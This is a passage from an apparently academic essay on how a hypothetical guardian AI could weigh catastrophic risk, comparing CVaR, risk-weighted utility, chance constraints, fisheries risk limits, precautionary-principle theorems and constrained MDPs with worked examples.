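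Attitudes to risk matter most for large gambles that nobody can repeat. In a long series of coin flips that each pay $10 or nothing, the average is almost certain to be close to $5 a flip, so even a cautious person should prefer the series to the same number of $4 payments. Gambles on extinction can't be repeated, so their outcomes don't average out in this way. A guardian AI also chooses for people whose attitudes to risk it does not know, so the Risk Principle would apply to it. However, Richard Pettigrew has used risk-weighted utility to question whether extinction is the outcome a cautious agent should avoid.

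Buchak speculates that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. An exponent of 2.5 gives nearly this ratio. She considers maximin beyond the limit because it gives the better outcomes no weight.

### Conditional value at risk

To calculate conditional value at risk (CVaR), we sort the possible returns from worst to best and take the average over the worst share α, which is the tail level. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a return G as

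CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(G) dγ

Here VaR_γ, the value at risk, is the lowest return z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least γ. At a tail level of 2%, the tail for Permit consists of a 1% chance of catastrophe, with a return of 0, and a 1% chance that the technology succeeds, with a return of 100. Its CVaR is the average of the two, 50. For Supervise, the tail consists of a 0.1% chance of 0 and a 1.9% chance of 60, so its CVaR is 57.

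A shorter definition, the average of all returns no higher than VaR_α, is common but correct only for continuous distributions. In this example, the 2% value at risk of Permit is 100, and every outcome of Permit is 100 or less, so the short definition gives the plain average of 99, which is far too high. An AI that used it would permit the technology at a tail level where Supervise scores higher under the exact definition.

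Maximising CVaR directly is awkward because the tail changes whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around this for financial portfolios. They work with losses and call the level β, which equals 1 − α. Converted to returns, their formula is

CVaR_α(G) = max_c { c − (1/α) E[max(c − G, 0)] }

The number c is a benchmark. For each possible benchmark, the formula multiplies the average shortfall below it by 1/α and subtracts the product from the benchmark. It then takes the highest result. For Supervise at a tail level of 2%, the best benchmark is 60, which gives 60 − 50 × 0.001 × 60 = 57, as before. A program can search for the best portfolio and the best benchmark at the same time, without first working out where the tail begins. If the program represents the uncertainty by a finite sample of scenarios, the portfolio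 problem reduces to linear programming, which standard software solves easily.

The dual form of CVaR describes the same quantity as a game against an adversary:

CVaR_α(G) = min_ξ E[ξG], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ, which cannot exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. With α at 2%, the adversary can make any outcome up to 50 times as likely. It raises the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 50% under Permit and from 0.1% to 5% under Supervise, which again gives 50 and 57. The robust MDP with k = 50 gives the same figures because its uncertainty set gives the adversary the same power in this example. An AI that distrusts its probabilities by a factor of 50 therefore makes the same choice here as one that trusts them but cares only about the worst 2% of outcomes.

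The tail level α sets where CVaR falls between the plain average and the worst case. When α is 1, the adversary cannot change anything, and CVaR equals the expected return. As α approaches 0, the limit on the adversary disappears, and CVaR approaches the worst outcome that has a positive probability. Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014) describe the same convergence to the worst case but number the levels in the opposite direction, so their most cautious level is close to 1. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that the levels in between are appealing because a risk measure such as CVaR, unlike a worst-case method, considers how likely each outcome is.

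In an MDP with many steps, the adversary has one budget for the whole run. Yinlam Chow and colleagues track it by adding to each state a number y, which starts at α. When the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, y becomes yξ, and the limit on later factors becomes 1/(yξ). As a result, the AI can stop being cautious just when people might want it to be most careful. Suppose α is 2% and the adversary uses its whole budget to make a warning event 50 times as likely. If the warning comes, y becomes 1, and the AI maximises the plain average from then on. Applying CVaR afresh at every step avoids this but is a different and often much more cautious rule.

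### How much weight a rare catastrophe gets

An AI that maximises CVaR permits the technology when α is above about 2.35%, supervises it when α is between about 0.12% and 2.35%, and forbids it when α is below about 0.12%. Under Buchak's rule, Permit is worth 100 × r(0.99), Supervise 60 × r(0.999) and Forbid 10. If r(p) = p^k, the AI switches from Permit to Supervise only when k reaches about 56, and from Supervise to Forbid only when k reaches about 1,790. The table gives the weight of the worst outcomes under several settings of both rules.

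| Rule | Weight on the worst 1% | Weight on the worst 0.1% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 1% | 0.1% | Permit |
| r(p) = p^2.5 | 2.5% | 0.25% | Permit |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 20% | 2% | Permit |
| CVaR, α = 2% | 50% | 5% | Supervise |
| r(p) = p^100 | 63% | 9.5% | Supervise |
| CVaR, α = 0.1% | 100% | 100% | Forbid |

At Buchak's suggested limit of k = 2.5, the weight on a 1% chance of catastrophe rises only to 2.5%, and Permit is still worth 97.5 against 59.9 for Supervise. An exponent of k multiplies the weight of a rare worst outcome by about k, while CVaR with a tail level of α multiplies it by up to 1/α. An exponent of 2.5 therefore treats a rare catastrophe much as CVaR does with a tail level of 40%. The caution that Buchak considers reasonable matters more when the risk is larger. If Supervise always cuts the chance of catastrophe to a tenth, an AI with k = 2.5 chooses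 it once the chance under Permit exceeds about 20%, whereas an AI that maximises expected benefit chooses it only above about 43%.

The low value of 40% depends partly on the assumption that a catastrophe is worth 0. In Buchak's climate example, the disaster is 20 times as bad as the gain is good, and a very mild attitude to risk changes the decision. A smooth weighting can magnify a terrible outcome's effect, but someone still has to judge how terrible the outcome is.

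Buchak's speculation about the two halves also leaves open how to treat rare events. The function r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) puts about 71% of the weight on the worse half of outcomes, compared with 82% for p^2.5, so it is less cautious by that measure. Yet it puts 10% of the weight on the worst 1% of outcomes and over 3% on the worst 0.1%. For a guardian AI, the important question is how much weight a reasonable person could put on the worst thousandth of outcomes, and she leaves the exact set of reasonable attitudes to further work.

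CVaR is a special case of REU in which r stays at 0 until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1. The flat part gives no weight to outcomes outside the worst α of cases. At a tail level of 5%, an AI maximizing CVaR therefore prefers a guaranteed 60 to a policy that yields 59 in the worst 5% of cases and a million in the rest. Buchak's objection to maximin, that it gives no credit for good outcomes, also applies to CVaR.

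A very small tail level can even make the AI indifferent to how likely a catastrophe is. At a tail level of 0.5%, a policy with a 1% chance of catastrophe and a benefit of 0 if it happens has a CVaR of 0. The same policy with a 50% chance also has a CVaR of 0, so CVaR gives the AI no reason to prefer the safer one. Buchak avoids this by assuming that r always increases, so that moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always makes an option better. She uses the same assumption to answer Peterson's proof that precautionary rules conflict with axioms of rational choice.

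Rigter's thesis partly fixes this with a method that finds the policies with the best CVaR and then picks the one among them with the highest average return. This method would choose correctly between a 1% and a 50% chance. It would not help in the example of the million, because the two options there do not tie on CVaR. A weighted sum of CVaR and the average would help there, but the designer would have to choose another number, the weight.

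### Caution that comes from training

These calculations assume that the AI has found the best policy under its criterion. An agent that learns by trial and error may settle on a more cautious one. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) studied the standard way of training an agent for CVaR in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. After the agent completes a batch of runs, the program keeps only the worst share α of them and adjusts the policy to improve those. With α at 5% and 400 runs in a batch, the agent learns from 20 runs.

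Their main experiment is a maze with two paths to a target worth 16 points. Each step subtracts a point, up to a total of 32. On the short path, a guard appears in 20% of runs and takes an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the guard, so it has the better CVaR at 5%, while the short path has the better average. The standard method learned neither path. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the runs in a batch, but these runs were never among the worst 5%, so the method never used them. In most batches, the worst runs reached neither the guard nor the target and all scored −32. Identical scores don't show which actions to change, so learning stopped.

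Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that more training rarely fixes it. If a quarter of a policy's runs share the same lowest score, the probability of escaping within a million updates, with the batch size and tail level above, is less than one in ten million.

Their remedy starts the tail level at 1, so that the agent learns from all its runs, and gradually lowers it to the target. It also makes dangerous conditions, such as an expensive guard, more common in training. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both parts were used. With only the gradual tail level, it learned the risky short path, and with only the harder conditions, it still didn't learn from its successful runs.

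In a driving simulation with a tail level of 1%, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other agents. The standard CVaR agent kept an excessive distance from the car ahead, yet its CVaR was worse than that of an agent trained only for the average. In a server-allocation task, the standard CVaR agent ran eight servers at all times. The combined method normally ran five, added more at peaks, and did better on both CVaR and the average. The extra caution did not improve safety in these cases, so timid behaviour in a trained AI is weak evidence that it has a strict criterion.

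McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem when CVaR is used to limit cost. Their agents maximise reward while keeping the average cost in the worst 5% of runs to at most 5. In their version of the maze, the short path costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it, and the long path always costs 4. If the guard appears in 15% of runs, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit, but its CVaR is 20, so only the long path is acceptable.

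McCarthy and colleagues trained each type of agent ten times. An existing risk-averse method found the long path in 60% of attempts when the guard appeared in 15% of runs, but in only 30% when it appeared in 10%. In the failed attempts, the agent could get stuck without taking either path, which they attribute to overestimating the cost of the long one. Their own method makes the agent more optimistic while it explores. Several neural networks estimate the reward and cost of each action, and where the estimates differ, the agent explores as if the reward were at the high end and the cost at the low end. The CVaR limit still applies to the policy it is learning. The new method raised the success rates to 100% and 80%, respectively.

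The gains were smaller in a harder task, in which the agent heats and cools a building through random power cuts. Rewards there are negative, and the optimistic agent scored about −1,299, compared with −1,418 for the existing method. Both met the CVaR limit. An agent with a limit only on its average cost scored −606 but exceeded the CVaR limit. Optimistic exploration closed only about 15% of the gap between the existing method and this agent, so most of the lost reward seems to result from the CVaR limit itself rather than from a failure of learning.

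McCarthy and colleagues describe the limit as holding the cost to 5 in 95% of runs, but CVaR is stricter. If the guard appeared in 4% of runs, the short path would cost 2 in the other 96%, yet its average cost over the worst 5% would be 16.4. They also do not guarantee safety during training. An optimistic agent learns that an action is dangerous partly by trying it, which is acceptable in a simulated maze but not with a real pathogen. A guardian AI would have to learn this in simulation, so its caution would depend on how well the simulator represents the danger.

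### Chance and model uncertainty together

A guardian AI faces two sources of uncertainty. A supervised technology may cause disaster by bad luck even if the AI's model is correct, and the model, like any simulator, may be wrong and understate the danger. More evidence can reduce only the second kind. Robust MDPs also address only the second, because they use the average return within each model.

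Rigter and colleagues cover both by assigning a prior probability to each model and applying CVaR to the return over all models and chance events. The agent updates its beliefs as it acts, and its policy can depend on everything it has observed. They prove that this CVaR equals the lowest expected return an adversary can cause by changing the prior and the transition probabilities within each model. For any model and course of events, the factors by which the adversary multiplies these probabilities can have a product of at most 1/α, where α is the tail level. At a tail level of 10%, for example, the adversary may double the probability of a pessimistic model and make a disastrous course of events within it five times as likely.

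Averaged over the four models used above to illustrate Cohen and Hutter's agent, the chance of catastrophe is 9.9% under Permit and about 3.7% under Supervise. An AI that maximises CVaR then permits the technology only if its tail level is above about 19%, and forbids it below about 4.4%. With the original probabilities, these thresholds were 2.35% and 0.12%. An AI with a tail level of 4% would have chosen Permit with those probabilities but now chooses Forbid, so a designer cannot judge how cautious a tail level is without knowing the prior.

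Rigter and colleagues tested their method on a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It does not know its probability of winning. The prior average is 10 in 11, but the prior is concentrated on games that the agent nearly always wins or nearly always loses. The results, over 2,000 runs, were as follows:

| What the agent maximises | Average final money | Average in the worst 20% | Average in the worst 3% |
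|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 3% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |

The odds favour the agent by ten to one on average, but at 3% it practically stops betting because losses tend to cluster. Under the actual prior, the chance of six losses in a row is about 1 in 54, since one loss makes it much more likely that the game is a bad one and that more losses will follow. If the agent treated every round as independent, with a 1 in 11 chance of losing, it would put that chance at about 1 in 1.8 million. An agent that averaged the models first and then maximised CVaR at 3% made this mistake, and it finished with nothing in the worst 3% of runs. A guardian AI that merges its models into a single forecast could similarly underestimate how often disasters happen together.

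The method requires a lot of computation. A more exact algorithm took over two hours on the betting game and was too slow for a larger task in which a car chooses a route. Rigter and colleagues' approximation handled both, but they say it is limited to fairly small problems and simple priors. The method also does not resolve Quiggin's worry about missing contingencies, because the adversary can only multiply probabilities, which leaves a danger with zero probability at zero.

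Another drawback of using one tail level for both kinds of uncertainty is that only the averaged probability matters in a single decision where the AI has no chance to learn. The AI would treat a 3.7% chance of catastrophe the same way whether experts had guessed it or scientists had measured it. Someone who is averse to ambiguity would object. Buchak treats attitudes to risk and to ambiguity as independent and shows how to combine them. We calculate the REU under each plausible set of probabilities, then take a weighted average of the highest and lowest results, as Farber does with expected utility. A designer could make an AI more cautious about guesses than about measured frequencies by raising the weight on the lowest result.

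## The view that the chance of catastrophe must stay under a limit

A designer who uses REU or CVaR has to say how bad a catastrophe is, because both rules average over outcomes. With a risk limit, the designer instead defines the catastrophe and sets the highest acceptable chance of it, δ. The AI then chooses the most beneficial option whose chance of catastrophe is at most δ. Researchers call this rule a chance constraint.

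Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a limit is often more intuitive than a number that sets the strength of risk aversion. In traffic control, for example, officials can ask for a 99% chance that a delay will be under an hour. Far more people could debate whether a 1% chance of disaster is too high than whether an exponent of 2.5 in Buchak's function r is too cautious. Outsiders can also compare the AI's forecasts with the limit.

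Many people object to putting a number on the harm of mass death. With a limit δ on the chance of catastrophe, nobody has to defend a figure for the value of civilisation, although δ still implies one because it determines how much benefit the AI gives up to reduce the risk.

### A limit on the whole run

In an MDP, the catastrophe C is the event that the agent enters an error state at any point in the run. The chance constraint is then

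maximise E[B] over all policies, subject to P(C) ≤ δ

The limit covers the whole run because small chances accumulate. If each of 100 decisions carries an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance over the run is about 9.5%. With one limit for the run, the agent can take more risk where risk brings the most benefit and less elsewhere.

A policy can meet a limit on the overall chance of catastrophe and still take large risks in rare situations. Suppose a warning sign appears in 2% of runs. A policy that accepts a 50% chance of catastrophe after the warning, and no risk otherwise, has an overall chance of 1%, so it meets a 1% limit. The designer could instead require, at every step, that the chance of catastrophe from that point on stay under 1%, but after a bad enough warning there may be no action that achieves this.

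### Why probabilities are harder to optimise than averages

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so an agent can calculate the value of a state from the immediate reward and the value of the next state. The probability that a total exceeds some level can't be split up this way. Suppose a factory has two production stages, each of which independently releases either 0 or 6 tonnes of a toxin with equal probability, and a lake dies if it receives more than 10 tonnes. The average release is 3 + 3 = 6 tonnes. The lake has a 25% chance of dying, but neither stage can kill it alone, so adding the stages' separate risks would give zero. To calculate the risk correctly, the agent has to keep track of how much toxin has already been released.

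The limit also makes the best plan harder to find. Suppose the chance of losing more than 40 must not exceed 5%. One plan loses 100 in a flood and another loses 100 in a drought. Each disaster has a 4% chance, and they never happen together. Both plans meet the limit, but an equal mixture of them loses 50 in either disaster, so it has an 8% chance of losing more than 40. Because a mixture of two acceptable plans can be unacceptable, a program that improves a plan in small steps may be unable to get from a poor plan to a better one. The mixture has a lower CVaR than either plan, since the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 50 for the mixture and 80 for each plan.

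The rule in this example is a limit on value at risk, which Prashanth and Fu describe as non-convex and hard to optimise. They consider searching for a guaranteed best policy under a risk constraint impractical, so they use methods that improve a policy gradually and may stop at one that is better only than similar policies.

A designer can avoid part of the difficulty by marking catastrophes as error states. The chance of entering one is the average of a score that equals 1 in runs with a catastrophe and 0 in all others, so methods for averages apply. But rare events are still hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe. For a limit of one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million runs, which only a simulator could supply.

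### The 5% rule in fisheries

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on how much fish their fleets can catch. In its advice on greater silver smelt, ICES (2025) defines the highest precautionary fishing pressure as the one that gives a 5% chance of the spawning stock falling below a critical size, here 59,730 tonnes. That pressure is 0.33, on a scale that measures how fast fishing kills fish. The pressure that gives the largest long-term catch from this stock is only 0.24, so the limit doesn't reduce that catch.

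The same kind of test applies to whole management plans. According to its *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary*, ICES judges a plan by the probability that the stock is below its critical size, and every plan it has evaluated since 2013 follows these criteria.

European Union law contains a similar limit. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries (part 1)* quotes Article 4.6 of the plan for Baltic cod, herring and sprat, which requires ministers to set quotas so that there is "less than a 5 % probability" of the stock falling below its critical size, where the fish may no longer reproduce well enough to sustain it. ICES applies a separate 5% cap in its long-term simulations, but this cap applies to each year separately, so the risk can accumulate over time.

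Sometimes no option meets the limit, as happened with central Baltic herring. ICES calculated that the plan's usual formula gave catches of 41,706 to 52,459 tonnes for 2024. Even with the lower catch, the stock had a 29% chance of being below the critical size in 2025, and ICES reported that the 5% condition would fail even with no fishing. ICES did not say which part of the plan should take priority. Stockholm University argues that Article 4.6 should, because it applies "in any event". A risk limit therefore needs a fallback, such as choosing the option with the lowest risk.

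Such a limit is easy to check, because ICES publishes the probability that a stock will fall below the critical size at different catch levels. Stockholm University's *Comment on ICES' advice* (2025) used ICES's forecast to show that a catch of about 26,000 tonnes of Bothnian herring in 2026 would meet the limit. The quota for 2025 was about 66,000 tonnes. However, governments can try to remove a limit that becomes expensive. In 2023, the European Commission and the fisheries ministers proposed deleting Article 4.6, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal.

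Outsiders check a forecast, which may be wrong. In 2018, ICES suggested a catch of 5,867 tonnes of western Baltic cod, and ministers approved 9,515. The large group of young fish born in 2016 turned out to be smaller than scientists had estimated, and the fishery collapsed within a few years. In the herring advice, ICES also warned that fleets were misreporting catches, which added uncertainty it could not quantify. Fisheries scientists can test their models against past catches and surveys, but forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way.

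### The running example under a limit

When choosing among Permit, Supervise and Forbid, the AI first rules out any option whose chance of catastrophe exceeds the limit, then takes the remaining option with the highest expected benefit.

| Risk limit δ | Options within the limit | Choice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | Permit, Supervise, Forbid | Permit | 99 |
| 0.1% up to 1% | Supervise, Forbid | Supervise | 59.94 |
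| Below 0.1% | Forbid | Forbid | 10 |

If the designer lowers the limit from 1% to 0.99%, the expected benefit drops by 39.06 units. Lowering the limit further makes no difference until it falls below 0.1%, when the benefit drops by another 49.94 units. A small change in the estimated risk can have the same effect. With a limit of 1%, a new study that raises the estimate for Permit from 1% to 1.01% reduces the expected benefit by 39.06 units.

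The jumps disappear if the AI may choose at random. Under a limit of 0.55%, it could toss a fair coin to choose between Permit and Supervise. The overall chance of catastrophe would be exactly 0.55%, and the expected benefit would be 79.47. But half the time the AI would permit a technology with a 1% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who set the limit at 0.55% would probably not accept the coin toss as a precaution.

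### Comparing acts by the chance of a fatal outcome

Under a chance constraint, whether an option is acceptable depends only on its probability of catastrophe. Against precautionary rules of this general kind, Sprenger cites a proof from Peterson's *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution. Under his simpler condition, we should prefer the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and be indifferent if both acts are equally likely to have one.

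Suppose two engineered organisms each have a 1% chance of causing a fatal outcome. The first has a 0.9% chance of killing a million people and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. For the second, these figures are reversed. Peterson's simpler condition ranks the organisms equally. But he also requires that, other things being equal, an act is better if a bad outcome is less likely, which makes the first organism better. His first theorem states that the simpler condition is inconsistent with this requirement and two standard ones: that we can rank all acts consistently, and that an act is not worse than another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible situation.

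A chance constraint has a similar weakness. If its designer defines catastrophe as the death of at least a million people, both organisms meet a 1% limit, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer the less dangerous one. The designer could set a lower limit for extinction than for smaller disasters, but would then have to choose several limits.

Peterson's milder condition requires us to prefer the safer of two acts, but only when their fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, and one act is sufficiently more likely than the other to lead to its fatal outcome. Peterson thinks no supporter of the precautionary principle could reasonably reject this condition.

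In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) rejects the condition because Peterson's formal version considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a repair team must fix a leak in a nuclear power plant, and either of two methods might kill them. Suppose, for illustration, that one method is fatal in a single situation with a 10% probability, and the other is fatal in eight situations with a 5% probability each. The second method is four times as dangerous, but the condition recommends it because 5% is less than 10%. If we merge the eight situations into one, the recommendation reverses.

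Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, replies that two situations should count as one if each act has the same result in both. He also treats the condition as a special case for choices in which each act has only one possible fatal outcome. If a precautionary rule leads to bad choices even in that case, the general rule is faulty too. A chance constraint avoids Boyer-Kassem's problem because P(C) already includes the probability of every route to catastrophe.

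Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's theorems assume a known list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. The damage refrigerants did to the ozone layer, for example, was unforeseen. This objection applies as much to chance constraints as to robust MDPs.

### Trading catastrophe risk against ordinary goods

Peterson's second theorem shows that the milder condition and his two standard requirements are inconsistent with what he calls an Archimedean condition, under which a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes can exactly offset some change in the chance of a fatal one. Boyer-Kassem illustrates such a trade-off with a gamble that pays +10, +5, −5 or −10, each with a probability of 25%. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving 10 points from −10 to −5 makes it better by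 the same amount. If we count −10 as fatal, the lower chance of the fatal outcome exactly makes up for the lower chance of the best one.

Boyer-Kassem does not find this surprising, because people who distinguish fatal outcomes from others usually think that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for fatal ones, and so have already rejected the Archimedean condition. Peterson defended his argument in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

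Steel objects to the word "exactly". Someone who can only sort outcomes into "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", and evidence into a few similar grades, cannot say precisely what would offset a higher chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson therefore requires only that a sufficient improvement in ordinary prospects can at least make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe. His example is AI research, which most people support because it promises benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses, even though it plausibly makes a catastrophe more likely. He considers the view that no such trade is ever acceptable too implausible to discuss seriously.

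Even this weaker condition leads to a contradiction. Suppose it applies when the chance of catastrophe rises by one percentage point, but not when it rises by 0.1 points. An AI is offered ten technologies in turn, each of which adds 0.1 points of risk and enough benefit to justify it. The AI accepts each one because it improves on the previous situation. After the tenth, the risk has risen by one point, so under the condition the AI should prefer the situation it started from. Its preferences now form a cycle, which violates transitivity, the requirement that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

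Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains even if some likelihoods and values cannot be compared. His theorems assume only that the decision-maker can say which options in any set are acceptable, not that they can rank them. This answers Boyer-Kassem's objection about comparing values, because someone can find two careers acceptable without thinking that one is better or that they are equally good. Stewart's version of the first theorem needs only the simpler precautionary condition and the assumption that making a worse outcome less likely improves an act.

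Stewart's second theorem replaces the Archimedean condition with the assumption that, in at least one pair of acts, the riskier act is acceptable even though its chance of catastrophe is high enough above the other's to trigger the milder condition. Under the milder condition, that act is unacceptable, so the contradiction is immediate. We therefore cannot hold both that a large enough difference in catastrophe risk settles every choice and that ordinary benefits justify such a difference in even one case. This does not prove that precaution is irrational, because a person can consistently hold either view and give up the other.

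Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. We first keep every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one credible set of probabilities, then choose the one whose lowest expected utility is highest, as in a robust MDP. With the uncertainty set for k = 50, Permit is best at the original risks and Supervise is best at the highest ones, but Forbid is never best, so the AI discards it. Supervise has the higher minimum of the other two, so the AI supervises the technology. Some supporters of precaution prefer the opposite order, with lexical utilities that put avoiding catastrophe first.

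### Approving risks one at a time

Stefánsson also considers a precautionary rule with a threshold, which is close to a chance constraint. Under this rule, we should prefer an act whose chance of catastrophe is at or below the threshold to one whose chance is above it. The rule avoids circular preferences, but it conflicts with a principle he calls Sub-alternative Dominance. Under that principle, a plan that is at least as good as another in every part is at least as good overall, provided the parts do not affect each other. For example, someone who prefers Boston to Miami in each season should prefer to live in Boston all year.

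Suppose a regulator with a 1% threshold considers 20 farm chemicals, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing an environmental catastrophe. Each chemical is well below the threshold and its benefits justify the risk, so the regulator approves it. Together, however, the chemicals have about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the same rule would prohibit approving the whole set, even though no chemical makes another more dangerous. Stefánsson argues that to apply the threshold consistently, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever submit for approval, which is impossible. A threshold that changed to fit each case would avoid the conflict, but he doubts that it could guide decisions in practice.

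Accepting each chemical but rejecting the set is not obviously irrational. A regulator can treat each approval as using up part of the acceptable risk, just as a family may be able to afford any one of several holidays but not all of them. The more serious problem is practical. An MDP that covers the whole run lets the AI plan how to use its 1%, but only for the decisions in its model, and a guardian AI would also have to reserve some of it for technologies that nobody has invented yet.

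### What a chance constraint gives up

A chance constraint does not satisfy all of the theorems' conditions, so the theorems do not make it incoherent. With a limit of 1%, the AI prefers Permit to Supervise, although the chance of catastrophe is 1% under Permit and 0.1% under Supervise. If a difference of 0.9 percentage points is enough for Peterson's milder condition to apply, the AI violates that condition. Among options within the limit, the AI is no more cautious than one that maximises expected benefit.

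Under this rule, no benefit can justify an option whose chance of catastrophe is above the limit. If Permit's benefit rose from 100 to a million, an AI with a limit of 0.5% would still choose Supervise. The rule becomes even more extreme when every option exceeds the limit, as with the Baltic herring. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 0.6% under Supervise and 0.55% under Forbid. If the AI falls back on the safest option, it forbids the technology, giving up about 50 units of expected benefit per decision to prevent, on average, one catastrophe in every 2,000 such decisions.

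A strict limit is hard to defend as an account of what matters. If the limit is 0.5%, a risk of 0.49% is nearly as bad as one of 0.51%, so it is strange to ignore differences in risk below the limit and refuse any trade above it. The better defence is that people need a rule they can enforce. If enough benefit made any risk acceptable, an AI that overestimated the benefits of a new technology could use that error to justify taking more risk. With a limit, it could not use the error to justify exceeding it. This is a good reason to add a limit to another criterion, but a weaker reason to rely on the limit alone.

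### Risks too small to count

Peterson's milder condition excludes fatal outcomes with negligible probability, much as Hopster's de minimis requirement excludes unrealistic threats. Boyer-Kassem admits that ignoring small risks is controversial in general, but notes that regulatory agencies do it and that writers on precaution mostly accept it.

Negligible risks can add up to a serious one. Stefánsson points out that his result about separate approvals still holds if the threshold only divides negligible risks from the rest. If a regulator ignores chances of one in a million and approves 10,000 independent projects, each carrying that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. A single danger can also be described as many negligible ones. A 1% chance of disaster might consist of 10,000 possible accidents, each with a chance of one in a million, and a rule that ignored each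 of them would ignore the entire danger. Any threshold should therefore apply to the total chance of catastrophe across all causes and decisions, although this brings back the problem of knowing future decisions.

Ignoring a small risk is also different from allowing it. Suppose the catastrophe has a value of −100,000 instead of 0. An AI that ignores any chance below 2% treats the technology as safe and chooses Permit, which it values at 100. An AI with a chance constraint of 2% is also allowed to choose Permit, but it still counts the catastrophe in expected benefit. The expected benefit is −901 for Permit, −40.06 for Supervise and 10 for Forbid, so it chooses Forbid. A designer who adopts a risk limit should therefore include the catastrophe when calculating expected benefit, even when its probability is well within the limit.

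## The view that harm should have a budget or come first

If a designer has classed both an event that kills a million people and one that kills everyone as catastrophes, a risk limit treats them the same. A designer who cares about the difference can measure how much harm a policy does and cap the expected amount. Someone who thinks that no benefit can justify any extra chance of catastrophe will want a stricter rule that picks the safest option and uses benefits only to break ties.

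### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP scores harm separately from reward. Every action brings some benefit and may also do some harm, and the agent has to solve

maximise E[B] over all policies, subject to E[H] ≤ d

Here H is the total harm over the run, and d is the harm budget, the highest expected harm the designer allows. A designer can set several budgets, for example one for deaths and another for pollution.

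Expected harm is easier to work with than a probability because the agent can add the averages from separate steps. But in the factory example, a budget on expected harm would not account for whether the total release ever exceeds the 10 tonnes that kill the lake.

When a harm either happens or does not, a budget for expected harm is equivalent to a limit on its probability. If H is 1 when civilisation ends and 0 otherwise, E[H] equals P(C), so a guardian AI makes the same choice with a harm budget of 0.5% as with a risk limit of 0.5%. The two rules can disagree when harms differ in size. For example, if project A has a 0.1% chance of killing 1,000 people and project B has a 50% chance of killing one person, A has more expected deaths (1 versus 0.5) but is less likely to kill anyone.

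| Project | Chance of any death | Expected deaths | Under a 1% limit on any death | Under a budget of 0.6 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| B | 50% | 0.5 | Forbidden | Allowed |

A supporter of precaution could defend either rule. The limit allows A because A will probably kill nobody, although a thousand people would die if it went wrong. B has an even chance of killing someone, but the budget allows it because it kills fewer people on average than A. A designer who imposed both rules would reject both projects.

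A budget in expected deaths gives no extra weight to large disasters. A third project with a one in two million chance of killing a million people also has 0.5 expected deaths, so it falls within the budget. People who think catastrophes deserve special treatment would object, and the designer could respond by making the harm score rise faster than the number of deaths. For extinction, however, the budget is already extremely strict. A chance of about one in 13 billion of killing eight billion people would use up a budget of 0.6, so an AI with this budget would forbid nearly every new technology.

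### How training sets the price of harm

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to turn the budget into a price. The Lagrangian combines benefit and harm in one formula:

L(π, λ) = E[B] − λ(E[H] − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price per unit of harm. At any given price, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest L. The training program then compares the policy's expected harm with the budget and adjusts the price:

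λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[H] − d))

η sets the size of each adjustment to the weight on harm. The weight rises when the agent is over budget and falls when it is under budget. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that lowering the weight lets the agent concentrate on its main task.

Suppose the guardian AI has a budget of 0.5%, λ starts at 0 and η is 10,000. The AI first chooses Permit, which is 0.5 percentage points over budget, so λ rises by 50 each round. After 87 rounds λ passes 4,340, above which the penalty for Permit's extra risk outweighs its extra benefit. The AI then switches to Supervise, which is 0.4 points under budget, so λ falls by 40 and the AI soon returns to Permit. From then on it switches between the two, choosing Permit in about four rounds out of nine, and the average chance of catastrophe settles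 at 0.5%.

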